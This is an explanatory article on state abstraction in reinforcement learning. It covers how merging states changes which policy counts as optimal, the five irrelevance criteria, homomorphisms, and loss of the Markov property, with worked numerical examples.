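# How State Abstraction Changes Which Policy Counts as Optimal

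## State abstraction and what "optimal" is measured against

In reinforcement learning and operations research, a state abstraction is a rule that treats several situations as one when making decisions. Examples include a medical program that records blood pressure only as low, normal or high, and a robot that ignores the colour of the walls. Merging situations makes the decision problem smaller and easier to solve, but a solution that is optimal for the smaller problem may perform poorly in the original one.

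### The decision problem

The usual model of a repeated decision is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Suppose a commuter looks out the window every morning, sees whether it is dry or raining, and either cycles to work or takes the bus. The weather is the state. Cycling earns a reward of 10 on a dry morning and 0 on a wet one, and the bus earns 6 in any weather. Each morning is dry with probability 0.8, whatever happened the day before.

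A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "cycle if it is dry, otherwise take the bus". The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward tomorrow is worth nine tenths of the same reward today. The value of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards. Taking the bus every day has a value of 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = 60. The weather-dependent rule earns an average of 9.2 each morning, so its value is 92.

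A Q-value is the expected total from taking one action now and following a given policy afterwards. If the commuter follows the weather-dependent rule from tomorrow, cycling on a dry morning has a Q-value of 10 + 0.9 × 92 = 92.8, and taking the bus has a Q-value of 88.8. Q-learning estimates Q-values by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate for each pairing of state and action, such as dry weather and cycling. After each step, it shifts the estimate for the pair it has just tried towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

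The Markov property holds when the current state and action predict the next state and reward as well as the full history would. The commuter's problem has this property, but would lose it if the bus company cancelled services after two wet days in a row, because today's weather alone would no longer predict how the bus ride turns out. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from data recorded under another, as when the commuter uses a diary of mostly bus journeys to judge how a year of cycling would have gone.

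### Why designers merge states

The number of states grows very fast with the number of variables that describe a situation. Thirty yes-or-no variables make more than a billion states. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) gives the example of a robot that picks up and places objects. The robot's planning time may be polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of objects.

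Limited data can also justify abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, bound the reward that a standard exploring algorithm loses while it learns through an abstraction. The main learning term grows with the square root of the number of abstract states and does not depend on the number of ground states (the states of the original problem). Merging 10,000 ground states into 100 abstract ones therefore shrinks this term tenfold. However, merging also adds a term that grows with every episode, however much data is collected, unless the merged states have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each abstract state. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* chooses between abstractions by trading off these two kinds of error, so with little data a coarse abstraction can be the better choice even when the designer knows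 that it ignores real differences between states.

Some states can be merged without any loss in performance. Abel's (2020) dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a wide, empty hallway with an exit along the far end. An agent's position across the width of the hallway doesn't affect the best action, so an abstraction can drop it and keep only the distance to the exit. The commuter's weather, however, does affect the best action.

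### The abstract model and its free weights

Formally, a state abstraction is a function φ that sends each ground state s to an abstract state x = φ(s). To turn the abstract states into a decision process of their own, one needs rewards and transition probabilities for them, and the common recipe is to average. Give every ground state s in x a weight w(s), with the weights inside each abstract state adding up to 1. Then

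R_φ(x, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summing over every s in x,

P_φ(x′ | x, a) = Σ w(s) Σ P(s′ | s, a), summing over every s in x and every s′ in x′.

The abstract reward for action a is the weighted average of the rewards that a earns in the merged states. The abstract probability of moving to x′ is the weighted average of the probabilities that a leads from each merged state to any state in x′.

Suppose the commuter's planning app drops the weather and has a single state, "morning". With a weight p on dry mornings, cycling earns 10p in the abstract model and the bus earns 6. Cycling is better when p is above 0.6, and the bus is better when p is below 0.6. The function φ is the same in both cases, so φ alone does not determine the abstract model or, in this example, which action is optimal in it.

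The construction does not determine the weights p. Abel and colleagues require only that the weights form a probability distribution within each abstract state, and Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe a range of abstract models for one problem and one φ. Kandemir and Çelikok treat the weights as unknown to the learner, so even a learner that knows every ground reward does not know the abstract rewards. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, take the weights from the states that the current policy visits, so changing the policy also changes the model.

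A program can also work with an implicit weighting and never write the model down. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, run Q-learning with φ(s) in place of s:

Q(φ(s), a) ← r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′), taking the maximum over the next action a′,

where the arrow stands for a partial step towards the right-hand side. Dry and wet mornings now feed the same running score, and the recorded experience sets the weights.

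*A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Congeduti and Oliehoek, 2022) describes models that avoid committing to one set of weights by keeping an interval for each averaged quantity. For the commuter, the reward for cycling would lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and the reward for the bus would be exactly 6. A planner who assumes the most favourable model would cycle, and one who assumes the least favourable would take the bus.

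Operations research uses a method that is similar to the averaging recipe and easy to confuse with it. Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, call the weights "disaggregation probabilities". In their aggregate problem, a step begins by drawing a ground state according to those probabilities, and the controller chooses an action after the draw, whereas in the averaging recipe it has to choose before. With p = 0.8, the commuter's problem is worth 92 in the operations-research version and 80 under the averaging recipe. The higher figure makes sense for the intended use, in which the aggregate values guide a controller that still observes the ground state when it acts. It would badly overstate what a controller that sees only "morning" can achieve.

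### Three policies called optimal

The ground optimum is the best policy when the agent can tell all ground states apart. For the commuter, this means cycling when it is dry and taking the bus when it is wet.

Once φ merges some states, a policy must behave the same way in all of them. The best expressible policy is the one with the highest true value under that constraint, meaning its value in the ground problem. Abel defines this value as an average over starting states. A ground optimum is best from every state, but Vereecken and colleagues point out that the expressible policies may not include one that is. One policy may be better from some states and another from others, so which is best can depend on where the problem starts.

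The abstract-model optimum is the policy with the highest value in the abstract model, whatever it earns in reality. Most planning and learning software that takes abstract states as input aims at this one. If the app gives dry and wet mornings equal weight, the three policies come apart:

| Policy | Dry morning | Wet morning | True value | Value in the abstract model (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
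| Ground optimum | cycle | bus | 92 | cannot be expressed |
| Best expressible policy | cycle | cycle | 80 | 50 |
| Abstract-model optimum | bus | bus | 60 | 60 |

The abstract model values the bus at 60, which is its actual value, so anyone who checked the app's forecast against a year of bus journeys would find it accurate. The error is in the value for cycling, and nobody then tries that policy.

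### Two ways to lose value

The commuter who follows the app falls 32 short of the ground optimum, for two reasons. Merging the states accounts for 12 of this, the drop from 92 to 80. No policy that ignores the weather can recover those 12, however much data the app collects. Recovering them requires a finer φ, at least where the best actions differ. Guan and colleagues trace this kind of loss to the order of two operations. Choosing the best action in each ground state and then averaging gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 per morning, while averaging first and then choosing a single action gives 8.

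The other 20, from 80 down to 60, comes from failing to find the best policy that the abstraction allows. Fixing this doesn't require changing φ, because setting p to its true value of 0.8 makes cycling optimal in the abstract model. A good result therefore requires an abstraction that can express a good policy, but Abel stresses that this is not sufficient.

Correcting the weights does not always fix poor performance, because the algorithm matters too. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) notes that different algorithms can reach different levels of performance on the same merged states. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, gives an example where the gap is very large. The agent is on a line of numbered positions. "Move" takes it one place towards position 1 at no cost, while "Stay" incurs a cost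 that rises with the position number. Every position has a twin where staying costs ε less, and φ merges each position with its twin. From the far end of the line, the best plan is to move at every step, and the abstraction can represent that plan exactly.

Russo first ran approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the Q-values of the current policy and switching to the action with the highest estimate. If the policy stays put at the next position, moving there scores only ε/2 higher than staying for one more step. Averaging with the twin at equal weights raises the score for staying by the same ε/2, so the two actions tie and the algorithm switches to Stay in places where staying greatly reduces the return. In a simulation with 200 states and γ = 0.99, it found an optimal policy at the second iteration but then abandoned it and ended up cycling between two poor ones.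 Policy gradient, which directly adjusts the policy to increase its true value, converged to the optimum on the same abstraction.

The theorems behind the simulation quantify the difference. Let ε be the largest gap in Q-value between merged states for the same action, under any expressible policy. Policy gradient converges to a policy that loses at most 2ε per period, while approximate policy iteration can lose γε/(4(1 − γ)) per period on a long enough line. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 against roughly 25. Both methods choose from essentially the same set of policies, so the difference comes entirely from how they search. Russo also constructed a second example in which policy iteration is just as brittle when states are weighted by how often the current policy visits them. The policy gradient result requires the starting distribution to reach every abstract state, and the analysis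 leaves out the error from estimating gradients with limited data.

When a policy on merged states performs poorly, the remedy may be a finer abstraction, or different weights or another algorithm on the existing abstraction. An auditor cannot determine which from the policy's score alone.

### Where the idea came from

State aggregation began as a way to make dynamic programming, which computes values backwards from later states to earlier ones, practical when there are too many states to list. Abel traces the work to Fox and to Whitt, whose papers in the 1970s examined how aggregation affects the resulting value function. In 1989 Bertsekas and Castañon introduced methods that adapt the groups during the computation. In 1994 Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan described aggregation as a common compact representation in reinforcement learning and extended it to "soft" groups, in which a state belongs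 partly to several. Two years later Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved an error bound for ordinary aggregation, in which each state belongs to one group, and Li and Bertsekas have since extended the bound to soft aggregation.

Artificial intelligence researchers had meanwhile proposed many tests for when two states are alike enough to merge. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought these tests into one framework of five criteria. The criteria differ in what merged states must share, ranging from the full one-step model to only the same optimal action.

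## Choosing what merged states must have in common

Under each of the five criteria of Li and colleagues, two ground states may enter the same abstract state only if a particular quantity is equal in both. The criteria differ in which quantity must match. A stricter criterion permits fewer merges and so leaves a larger abstract problem, but it guarantees more about the resulting policy.

### The five criteria

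Model-irrelevance, which computer scientists also call bisimulation, is the strictest. Abel writes it as two conditions. If φ merges s₁ and s₂, then for every action a and every abstract state x′,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a),

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summing over every s′ in x′.

Merged states therefore have the same rewards and the same chance of leading to each group, though they may lead to different ground states. In the hallway with an exit along its far end, two people walking forward side by side step onto different tiles, but both tiles are one step closer to the exit.

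The other four criteria compare Q-values instead of single steps. Qπ-irrelevance requires every action to have the same Q-value in merged states, whichever policy π the agent follows afterwards. Q*-irrelevance requires this only for Q*, the Q-values under an optimal policy. Under a*-irrelevance, merged states must share an optimal action that has the same value in each. π*-irrelevance also requires a shared optimal action, but its value can differ between the states.

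Each row below shows two states that satisfy that row's criterion. From the second row on, the states fail the criterion in the row above, and the problem ends after the rewards shown. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now.

| Criterion | One state | The other state | What the weights can change in the abstract model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | odd date: cycling pays 8, the bus 6 | even date: cycling pays 8, the bus 6 | nothing |
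| Qπ-irrelevance | 9 now | 10 at the next step | rewards and transitions |
| Q*-irrelevance | 10 at the next step | a choice of 10 or 0 at the next step | also the values of poor policies |
| a*-irrelevance | cycling pays 10, the bus 6 | cycling pays 10, the bus 2 | also the values of poor actions |
| π*-irrelevance | cycling pays 10, the bus 6 | cycling pays 8, the bus 6 | also which policy is optimal |

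The last column concerns the weights w(s). Under model-irrelevance, the numbers being averaged are equal, so every weighting produces the same abstract model. In the Qπ row, putting weight w on the state with the immediate reward gives an abstract reward of 9w and a 1 − w chance of receiving 10 one step later. The reward and the transition both depend on w, but the discounted total, 9w + 0.9 × 10 × (1 − w), is always 9. In the rows further down, the weights affect more of what a planner computes from the model.

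### Why each criterion implies the next

Li and colleagues proved that any abstraction that satisfies one of these criteria also satisfies all the more lenient ones. The proof that model-irrelevance implies Qπ-irrelevance uses induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every value is zero. If merged states have equal values with k steps left, their Q-values are also equal with k + 1 steps left, because an action earns the same reward in both states and reaches each abstract state with the same probability, and all members of that abstract state have equal values with k steps left. The Q-values therefore stay equal as k grows.

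This argument assumes that the policy acts the same way in merged states. Li and colleagues state the result for any policy, but *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the policy acts differently in two merged states. The odd and even dates in the table can provide another if they strictly alternate and the commuter cycles on odd dates and takes the bus on even ones. The rewards and transitions match perfectly, but cycling has a Q-value of about 70.5 on an odd date, which is followed by a bus day, and about 71.5 on an even date, which is followed by a cycling day.

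The implication holds again if Qπ-irrelevance covers only policies expressible in terms of φ(s). A program that sees only φ(s) cannot follow any others, so little is lost in practice. The restriction does matter when someone uses the merged states to evaluate a doctor or a driver who could see the details that φ omits.

Under this narrower definition, proving Q*-irrelevance requires first showing that some ground optimum is expressible. Exact policy iteration can start from any expressible policy and switch in every state to the action with the highest Q-value under that policy. Merged states have equal Q-values, so they can all switch to the same action, which keeps the new policy expressible. In any finite problem, repeating this step reaches a ground optimum. Because that optimum is expressible, its Q-values are equal in merged states, as Q*-irrelevance requires.

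If every action has the same optimal Q-value in two states, the states also share a best action and its value, as a*-irrelevance requires. π*-irrelevance drops the condition on the value and requires only a shared best action.

### Planning with the abstract model

Li and colleagues proved that if a planner builds the abstract model and solves it exactly, the resulting policy is optimal in the ground problem under model-, Qπ-, Q*- and a*-irrelevance. The policy can be suboptimal under π*-irrelevance.

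The four positive cases have the same proof. Let V*(s) be the value of ground state s under an optimal policy. Under each of the four criteria, all members of an abstract state x have the same V*, so one can write it as v(x). If the planner uses v(x′) as the value of arriving in x′, the score of action a in x is

R_φ(x, a) + γ Σ P_φ(x′ | x, a) v(x′) = Σ w(s) Q*(s, a),

where the left-hand sum runs over abstract states x′ and the right-hand sum over every s in x. The two sides are equal because arriving in x′ is worth the same wherever in x′ the agent lands.

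The common optimal action scores exactly v(x), and any other action scores an average of numbers that are at most v(x). The best score is therefore v(x), so v solves the abstract model's optimality equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Another action can tie for best only if it is optimal in every member with a positive weight. So if every member has a positive weight, any action the planner picks is optimal in the ground problem.

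This proof does not require accurate weights. A designer who has established a*-irrelevance can use equal weights, or the proportions in an unrepresentative dataset, and still obtain a ground optimum. But under π*-irrelevance, members of x′ may have different values, so there is no single number v(x′) to put into the equation.

### A good policy that the planner rejects

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, illustrate the failure with four states described by two variables, X and Y. The two actions are called solid and dashed, after the arrows in the paper's diagram, and rewards are not discounted. At X = 0, the solid action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where either action gives 3 and ends the episode. The dashed action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. Both of these later states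 have X = 1.

So from X = 0, solid is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and dashed is worth 1 + 1 = 2, regardless of Y. Jong and Stone's Q-values after 50 episodes of learning fit these totals. In the two X = 0 states, they were 2.81 and 2.93 for solid, and 1.92 and 1.48 for dashed.

An agent can act optimally here without looking at Y, by choosing solid when X = 0 and dashed when X = 1. Dropping Y therefore satisfies π*-irrelevance, but it does not satisfy a*-irrelevance because the two X = 1 states have different values, 3 and 1.

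Let w be the weight on the state worth 3. In the abstract model, the best action at X = 1 is dashed, with a value of 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w. From X = 0, both actions now lead to this same abstract state. Solid scores 0 + 1 + 2w and dashed scores 1 + 1 + 2w, so dashed looks better by 1 under every weighting. With equal weights, the four possible policies compare as follows:

| Action at X = 0 | Action at X = 1 | True value from X = 0 | Value in the abstract model |
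|---|---|---|---|
| solid | dashed | 3 | 2 |
| solid | solid | 3 | 1.5 |
| dashed | dashed | 2 | 3 |
| dashed | solid | 1 | 2.5 |

The two policies that earn 3 rank below the two that earn less. Accurate weights would have corrected the commuter's planning app, but no weights help here, because the planner needs a different value for X = 1 depending on which of the two ways it was reached, and the abstraction provides only one value.

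More experience does not correct the mistake either. A Q-learning program that drops Y learns to prefer the dashed action, so it mostly visits the state worth 1, and its estimate for X = 1 falls towards 1. It then predicts a total reward of about 2 from X = 0 and receives 2, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

Jong and Stone credit the general point to McCallum, who observed in 1995 that the distinctions needed to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it. The point also explains why Abel's survey may seem to contradict itself when it lists a value loss of zero for π*-irrelevance and then reports that such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. The zero is the loss for the best policy the abstraction can express, while the warning is about the policy a planner gets from the abstract model.

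Some merges that satisfy only π*-irrelevance are harmless. In the Taxi problem, a standard test with 500 states, a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to a destination. Jong and Stone found through tests that the destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is on board. But it changes the total reward, because each move has a reward of −1 and some destinations are farther away, so merging over destinations violates a*-irrelevance.

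However, the taxi's actions before the pick-up don't change the destination. If the four destinations have the same weights at every taxi position, averaging over them leaves the best action unchanged. If the weights vary with position, perhaps because the recorded taxis near one landmark happened to have short trips, the area around that landmark would look better than it is. The risk of this kind of error is greater in the four-state example because the agent's choice determines which of the merged states comes next.

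### Learning on merged states

Li and colleagues proved a separate theorem for Q-learning. Under model-, Qπ- and Q*-irrelevance, Q-learning on the abstract states converges, and the resulting policy is optimal in the ground problem. Under a*-irrelevance, the estimates may never converge, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. Under π*-irrelevance, the estimates can converge to values that give a suboptimal policy, as in the four-state example.

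To see why Q*-irrelevance is enough, suppose the estimates already equal Q*. When the program tries action a in a member s of abstract state x, the target of its update, r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′), is on average Q*(s, a). This value is the same for every s in x, so the updates don't change the estimate on average. If the estimates are wrong, their errors affect only the discounted term, so the target's average error is at most γ times the largest error in the estimates. The theorem also needs the usual conditions for Q-learning: the program must keep trying every action in every abstract state, and its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate.

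Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* applies the same idea to a program that divides a task into subtasks and drops different variables in each. The learner has no access to the dropped variables, but the expected quantity it has to estimate does not depend on them.

Under a*-irrelevance, this holds only for the common optimal action. Consider the two states in the table where cycling gives 10 in both, and the bus gives 6 in one and 2 in the other. The estimate for cycling goes to 10. The estimate for the bus lies between 2 and 6, depending on how often the program has recently tried the bus in each state. If the program's behaviour keeps changing, those frequencies can keep changing too, and the estimate drifts. Walsh and colleagues note that it converges if the behaviour is fixed. In both cases the estimate for the bus stays below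 10, so the program chooses cycling.

A stable learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a merge yields an optimal policy, because the estimates may drift under an abstraction that does and settle under one that doesn't. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work under π*-irrelevance. Such methods compare policies by the reward they earn, and in the four-state example one policy earns 3 and the other earns 2.

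### Which criterion to use

For a planner that only needs an optimal policy, a*-irrelevance permits the smallest abstract problem with a guarantee. Q*-irrelevance also gives correct Q-values for the other actions, which matters if a hospital wants to know how much worse the second-best treatment is. Assessing policies that are not optimal requires Qπ-irrelevance or model-irrelevance, because Q*-irrelevance treats a guaranteed reward of 10 and a choice between 10 and 0 as equivalent, even though a careless agent would earn different amounts from them.

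Walsh and colleagues show how much work the choice of criterion can save. Their algorithm solves a set of small source problems, applies one of the criteria to each, and keeps every variable that matters in any of them. It then uses only those variables in a new, larger problem. Their example is a grid whose state consists of a position (X, Y) and two other variables, Color and Counter, each with d possible values. The action CounterUp raises Counter by one and costs 1. ColorUp raises Color by one and costs 1 plus the current value of Color.

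- Under Q*-irrelevance the algorithm kept Color, Y and X. Counter has no effect on any reward, but Color affects the cost of ColorUp and therefore one of the Q-values.
- Under a*-irrelevance it kept Y and X. ColorUp is never the best action, so its exact cost doesn't matter.
- Under π*-irrelevance it kept only X. The best action depends on X alone, but the reward still to come depends on Y as well.

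If Color and Counter have 100 values each, the original problem has 10,000 states for each grid position. Q*-irrelevance reduces that number to 100, and a*-irrelevance reduces it to one. Keeping only X shrinks the problem further, but ordinary dynamic programming then returns a suboptimal policy.

The algorithm has to solve the source problems before it can find out which states satisfy Q*- or a*-irrelevance, so the effort is worthwhile only if the abstraction is useful on other problems. Walsh and colleagues assume many source problems in their guarantees, and warn that with few, or with an unusual new problem, the algorithm may drop a variable that is needed. Which states can be merged also depends on the reward function. If ColorUp began to earn a large reward, Color could affect the best action.

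The structure of a task is sometimes enough to prove Q*-irrelevance without computing Q*. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) does this for a robot that places pegs on disks. The proof uses the time limit and the starting arrangement to show that the future reward under an optimal policy depends on only a few facts about the scene. It also indicates that the robot's observations must distinguish pegs, disks, pegs already placed and empty space. The paper has no comparison with learning on the full problem, because the system ran out of memory without the abstraction.

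π*-irrelevance is attractive because it is easier to detect. In slides on their method, Jong and Stone point out that checking for a common one-step model requires the true model, and that the result depends on how the other states are grouped. Checking for a common optimal action requires only a learned policy, and each group of states can be examined separately.

Even this check can mislead when two actions are equally good. In Jong and Stone's run on the four-state example, the estimates in the state where both actions yield 3 were 3.00 and 2.60. Someone who took these at face value would wrongly conclude that one action is better there and that Y matters. Their method therefore compares estimates from many runs, and it uses the merged states only in temporary sub-policies that the agent can decline to follow.

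### Matching actions as well as states

All five criteria compare an action in one state with the action of the same name in another, which rules out merging mirror-image states. Consider a corridor of five cells in a row, with an exit beyond each end and a reward of −1 per step. Cells 1 and 5 are both one step from an exit, but the best action is left in cell 1 and right in cell 5, so they cannot be merged even under π*-irrelevance.

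Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended earlier methods for shrinking decision problems to cover such symmetries. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework on the concept of a homomorphism. A homomorphism consists of a function φ for the states and, for each ground state s, a function g_s that translates the actions available in s into abstract actions. The abstract problem, with rewards R̄ and transition probabilities P̄, must satisfy

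R̄(φ(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a),

P̄(x′ | φ(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summing over every s′ in x′.

If every g_s leaves the actions as they are, these conditions reduce to model-irrelevance.

In the corridor, φ can merge cell 1 with cell 5 and cell 2 with cell 4. The abstract actions are "outward" and "inward", and g_s translates left as outward in cells 1 and 2 and right as outward in cells 4 and 5. In the middle cell, left and right both lead to the merged pair of cells 2 and 4, so either can count as outward. The abstract problem has three states instead of five, and its optimal policy is to go outward. The translated policy is optimal in the corridor by the same step-counting argument as for model-irrelevance, with actions matched through g_s.

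However, the controller must translate "outward" into left or right, which requires knowing which half of the corridor it is in, and φ discards that information. A homomorphism can therefore speed up planning for a controller that still observes the ground state. But a controller that sees only the distance to the nearest exit, and can only move left or right, is not guaranteed to act optimally. If it always goes left, it needs five steps to exit from cell 5 instead of one.

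Exact symmetry is rare outside designed examples, and Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, extended the framework to inexact matches. Recent work has instead looked for a weaker exact condition. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, treat each abstract state as a probability distribution over ground states, and these distributions may overlap. They write the distributions as the rows of a matrix P_ν. For every ground policy π, with transition matrix P_π and reward vector R_π, they require an abstract process with transition matrix P_U and reward vector R_U such that

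P_U P_ν = P_ν P_π and R_U = P_ν R_π.

Under the first equation, two ways of taking a step must give the same distribution over ground states. One is to move to a new abstract state and then draw a ground state from it. The other is to draw a ground state first and then move in the ground problem. The value of an abstract state is therefore the weighted average of the values of its ground states. A policy that is best from every ground state also has the highest averages, so it is optimal in the abstract process too.

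Zhao and colleagues proved that such an abstract process exists for every policy if and only if each next-state distribution P(· | s, a) is a linear combination of the rows of P_ν. There must therefore be at least r abstract states, where r is the number of linearly independent next-state distributions. Their example has three next-state distributions, one of which is an equal mixture of the other two. Two abstract states are enough in this case, while a homomorphism in Ravindran's sense would need at least three.

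The commuter's problem is an extreme case. The chance of a dry morning is always the same, so there is only one next-state distribution, and r is 1. With weights 0.8 and 0.2, a single abstract state meets the condition, and the resulting one-state process gives the ground optimum its true value of 92. Equal weights do not meet the condition.

As in the operations-research version of aggregation, a controller that sees only "morning" cannot achieve that figure. Zhao and colleagues optimise policies over ground states and use the smaller process only to compute their values faster. Their guarantee, which they call "optimal policy equivalence", does not mean that a controller could act on the abstract state alone.

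The experiments tested the condition on problems with 100 ground states, including random problems, two connected queues and a grid of four rooms. With r abstract states, the algorithm converged to the optimal value. With 80, 50 or 20 per cent of r, its performance oscillated and it did not always reach the optimum. The possible reduction in the number of states depends on r, which is often close to the number of ground states. In the four-room grid the two were equal, so meeting the condition allowed no reduction.

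## When the merged process loses the Markov property

The abstract model is always Markov because averaging gives it one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each abstract state and action. But the sequence of abstract states that a controller encounters in practice may not be Markov. If earlier actions help predict what happens next, a policy that uses only the current abstract state can do much worse than one that remembers earlier steps, and sometimes worse than one that chooses actions at random.

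### How merging makes the past matter

Vereecken and colleagues show the problem with an example that has five ground states (1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4) and two actions (a and b). In state 1, action a leads to 2a and action b leads to 2b. Taking a in 2a leads to state 3 and earns 0, while taking a in 2b leads to state 4 and earns 1. The current ground state and action fully determine the next state and reward.

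Now let φ merge 2a and 2b into one abstract state, 2. For a controller that takes a in state 2, the chance of arriving in 3 depends on what it did in state 1:

Pr(3 | in 2, takes a, took a before) = 1,

Pr(3 | in 2, takes a, took b before) = 0.

The expected reward is 0 for a-then-a and 1 for b-then-a, but the abstract model predicts the same reward for both. With weight w on 2a, it gives a probability w of reaching 3 and an expected reward of 1 − w, which can't be correct for both sequences whatever the value of w. At w = 0.5, for example, it predicts 0.5 for each.

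Remembering one action solves the problem in this case. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh et al., 2021) gives a four-state example where no fixed amount of memory is enough. Its φ merges two of the states, and an agent can repeat one action any number of times without leaving the merged pair. The agent's true state depends on where it entered the pair from, so after N repetitions it has to remember N + 1 steps back.

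To predict correctly, the controller must replace the fixed weights w(s) with a belief, which is the probability of each ground state given everything it has seen and done. Merging turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the ground states are Markov but the controller sees only an observation that may not identify the ground state. State abstraction is the special case in which each ground state s always produces the observation φ(s).

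### What a fixed rule can lose

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) measures the possible loss in an example with only two ground states, here called left and right. Action A always leads to the left state and action B to the right. An action that changes the state gives a reward of R, and an action that leaves it unchanged gives −R. φ merges the two states, so the controller always gets the same observation.

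With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ground optimum: always switch to the other state | 1 at every step | 10 |
| Alternate A and B | 1 or −1 at first, then 1 at every step | 10 or 8 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always A, or always B | 1 or −1 at first, then −1 at every step | −8 or −10 |

Where a row has two values, the result depends on the starting state. A policy that always chooses A can earn 1 once, by moving from right to left, but then stays there and loses 1 at every step. Its value is at best 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so the best fixed deterministic rule is close to −10, the lowest value any policy could have. The gap of 18 between this value and the ground optimum is proportional to R, which is how Singh and colleagues proved that merging two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

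Flipping a coin does better than either fixed rule because it sometimes changes the state by chance. Alternating does better still, but it isn't a function of the current abstract state, because the controller also needs its last action or whether the step number is odd or even. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. In a fully observed Markov decision process, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, so most algorithms search only for policies of this kind.

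Better weights could fix the commuter's app in the earlier example because the weather did not depend on the commuter's actions, but here the policy determines the weights. Always choosing A keeps the system on the left, where B would earn 1. Once the controller switches to always choosing B, the system stays on the right, where A would earn 1. A planner that keeps updating its weights to match its current policy would alternate between these two policies, which both lose 1 per step.

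The observation in this example never changes, so the next one is perfectly predictable, but the history improves the prediction of the reward. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, likewise note that a constant state satisfies the Markov condition for transitions but can be insufficient for predicting rewards. The merged process is fully Markov only if the condition holds for both transitions and rewards.

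### Optimal from which starting point?

Once states are merged, the best expressible policy can depend on where the problem starts. Suppose the commuter drives home from either the office or the gym, and the navigation app merges one junction on the office route with one on the gym route. Turning left earns 10 at the office junction and 0 at the gym junction, while turning right earns 0 at the office junction and 6 at the gym junction. If a share p of trips starts at the office, left earns 10p on average and right earns 6(1 − p), so left is better when p is above 0.375 and right is better when p is below it.

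Singh and colleagues proved that there need not be a stationary policy that is best from every observation, or one that is best from every underlying state. Changing the policy changes both the value of each underlying state and the distribution of underlying states within each observation, so it can raise the value of one observation while lowering that of another.

Even in the two-state example, the best stationary policy depends slightly on where the system starts. Under a policy that chooses A with probability p, the average reward from the second step onwards is −(1 − 2p)², which is highest at p = 0.5. If the system is equally likely to start on either side, p = 0.5 is the best stationary policy. But if it always starts on the right, A is more likely to be rewarded at the first step, and choosing A about 53 per cent of the time raises the policy's value from 0 to 0.03.

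"Optimal" thus needs a rule for combining the values of different observations into one score. One option is to weight each observation by the probability of starting there, but Singh and colleagues object that this gives the start too much importance in a problem that goes on forever. They prefer to weight each observation X by P^π(X), the share of time that policy π spends there in the long run. If ρ^π is the average reward per step, then

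Σ P^π(X) V^π(X) = ρ^π / (1 − γ), summing over every observation X.

Let L be the left-hand side. The long-run shares stay the same from one step to the next, so L equals the average reward now plus γ times L. Solving L = ρ^π + γL gives L = ρ^π/(1 − γ). The discount factor only rescales the score, so the best policy is the one with the highest average reward.

But this changes the objective and can reverse the ranking of two policies. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives an example with two ground states, 0 and 1. Action α earns 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β earns 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. With γ = 0.2, always choosing α is optimal in the ground process. It is worth 0.21 from state 0 and 1.04 from state 1, compared with 0.06 and 0.56 for always choosing β. But the average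 reward per step is 1/6 for α and 1/4 for β, because β leads more often to state 1, where both actions earn more. Ranking policies by average reward would therefore favor β, even though it is worse from both starting states at this discount factor.

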